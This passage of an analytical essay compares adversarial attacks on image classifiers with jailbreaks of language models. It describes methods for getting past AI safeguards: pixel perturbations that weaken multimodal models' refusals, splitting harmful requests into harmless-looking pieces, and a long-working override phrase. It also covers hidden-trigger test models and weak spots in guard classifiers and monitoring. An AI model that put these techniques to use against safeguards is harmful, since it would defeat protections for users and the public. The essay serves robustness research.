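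The first half of the image record has already repeated with language models. Whether the second half will repeat is still unknown, because none of the language models in that study had been adversarially trained with the attack running during training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pattern in how researchers test their defences doesn't show what defences can achieve. Some differences between image classifiers and language models make language models easier to defend, while others make them harder to defend.

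| | Image classifiers | Language models | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | A small, exact limit, such as 8/255 per pixel | Any text, over any number of messages | Attacker |
| Definition of failure | A wrong label | A harmful answer, as somebody judges it | Attacker, though the defender may refuse |
| Automated attacks | Fast and reliable | Slow, and often weaker than people | Mixed |
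| Human attackers | Design the attack, then let a program find the inputs | Write many of the best attacks themselves | Attacker |
| Updating, monitoring, banning | Usually none, since tests give the attacker a fixed network | Available to a hosted service, lost once the weights are public | Defender, if the model is hosted |

The first row matters most for adversarial training because an image attacker has to stay within the range of changes that the training searched, while someone writing a jailbreak doesn't.

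The difference in the second row partly favors language models. An image classifier under attack has to give the one correct label, whereas a language model only has to avoid giving certain help, and it can always refuse. Some researchers therefore think jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers. Rando and colleagues answer that a rule like "never give this help" is hard to enforce, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. Developers also have to limit how often a model refuses, or it will turn down legitimate requests. Still, the option to refuse is a real advantage, and the usual image tests have no equivalent.

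Defenders of a language model can also check its answer, which contains the material the developer wants to stop. A guard classifier can do this however the attacker disguised the prompt, and Schwinn and colleagues accept that such classifiers have produced strong results. They count this as an opportunity that image researchers never had. An image classifier outputs only a label, and the word "cat" contains no sign that the picture was really a dog. Defenders could only look for traces of tampering in the picture, and in an early study Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined.

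Text may also be easier to defend than images because it gives the attacker fewer small effects to add up. An image can have a million numbers to adjust, each by as little as the attacker likes, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words. Trying every possible prompt is still no more practical than trying every image, since a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 make 10^5,000 prompts. When Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend, Carlini replied that the problem may be easier to solve but that a solution is harder to recognise.

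The weakness of automated attacks makes jailbreaking harder for attackers who have no skill at writing jailbreaks. It also leaves developers without the fast, reliable search that made adversarial training work on images.

The difference in the last row comes more from the setting than from the model. In image research, the attacker has a copy of the network and can search it for weaknesses indefinitely without being noticed. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot has to send each attempt to the company that runs it, which can then close the account or fix the weakness.

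Rando and colleagues don't deny that such measures protect people. They worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so a company may look safe because nobody could examine its systems. A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts makes the same complaint. It agrees that systems have become more robust in practice, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components. That is a problem for scientists who want to know whether the model itself has improved, though it might not matter to a company that only wants to stop misuse.

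Software security may be a better precedent for hosted services than image classifiers are. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for unknown software flaws, in which neither side wins permanently. The important measure in such a contest is how much effort attack takes relative to defence. They think the balance currently favours the attacker, because bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks and one short, well-known phrase overrode the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months.

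The same precedent also supports a more hopeful conclusion. Programmers spent decades trying to stop attackers from corrupting memory in languages such as C and never fully succeeded, but newer languages prevent most of these errors by design. Williams-King and colleagues therefore want developers to stop patching language models and redesign them for security from the start, with a firm boundary between instructions and the data a model reads. They count most present safety training as patching. Such a boundary would mainly help against prompt injection, however. A user who asks for something harmful is giving an instruction, so separating instructions from data would not help the model recognize that it should decline.

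### Language models that accept images

The record with image classifiers applies almost directly to the many chatbots that now accept pictures. A network called a vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes along with the embeddings of the user's text. Pixel values, unlike text, can change by small amounts, so an attacker who has the weights can follow a gradient from the model's answer back to the image. This makes it easier to search for an attack using images than using text.

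Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes a 2024 experiment by Ashwinee Panda and colleagues on three such models, Mini-GPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The team adjusted the pixels of a picture of a panda to make the models more likely to produce a few kinds of derogatory text, then paired the picture with harmful questions. The altered picture weakened the models' refusals. The team was surprised that the effect extended well beyond the few cases they had optimised for, including to questions about violent crime. Panda says changing some pixels is easier than working out which words will have the same effect.

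The models were research systems with far less safety training than current products, and the article gives no success rates, so the experiment doesn't show how vulnerable today's chatbots are. But it weakens the hope that language models are safe from the attacks that work on image classifiers because they read text as whole tokens. A developer who adds image input also adds the continuous input that made image classifiers so hard to defend.

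The tight limit on pixel changes may not apply. Image researchers set it so that a person would still see the original object. Somebody jailbreaking their own chatbot has nobody to deceive, so they can upload a picture that looks like static. The limit matters only when the attacker wants another person to pass the picture on without noticing anything odd.

Defences from image research carry over only in part to language models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training among the few defences that survive adaptive attacks, but says that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack. The paper finds no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems of this type. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that adversarial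 training of generative models is beyond many research groups because of its cost and the specialised hardware it needs.

A guard classifier that reads only the answer has an advantage here, because altered pixels never reach it. That protection depends on the answer being text. Robey's team has also attacked language models that control robots and self-driving cars, and found these systems much more vulnerable than the models alone, especially when the input includes both images and text. The harmful output of these systems is a movement, which a filter for dangerous text won't catch.

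### What would show that the analogy holds or fails

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and researchers need a way to tell which. Schwinn and colleagues propose testing attacks on a model that is known to be breakable. A developer fine-tunes the model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden trigger. Since a working input exists, an attack that can't extract the key must be too weak.

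If an attack recovers the key from 95 of 100 such models but breaks a new defence on only 5% of requests, the 5% is some evidence that the defence works, but it would be very weak evidence if the attack recovered only ten keys. An arbitrary trigger could be much harder to find than a plausible rewording, so failing to find one doesn't prove that an attack is bad at jailbreaks. The test would also miss attacks that people discover by trial and error, such as the past-tense rewordings. Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise this last objection to simplified tests.

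With better attacks, researchers could check whether the second half of the image record holds for language models. They would train a language model with the attack running in the loop, then give its weights to informed testers. On images, robustness from this kind of training survived such testing, at 47% in 2018. If a language model also keeps a good part of its robustness, and later teams can build on it, the image record is a fair and mildly encouraging guide. If its robustness drops to nearly nothing, as it did for the other image defences, the image record was too optimistic a guide, most likely because no training can search all possible text as it searches a bounded range of pixel changes.

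Hosted services need a separate test. Testers could attack the same model twice, once as a private copy and once through the ordinary service, with monitoring, bans and repairs in place. If the service took much more effort to break, the record with image classifiers would predict how the model behaves but not how easily people can misuse the product. If skilled testers could break the service with almost as little effort as the private copy, these measures would add little, and the record would predict misuse of the product too. For models whose weights anyone can download, only the test on the private copy matters, because attackers are already in the same position as those who broke the image defences.
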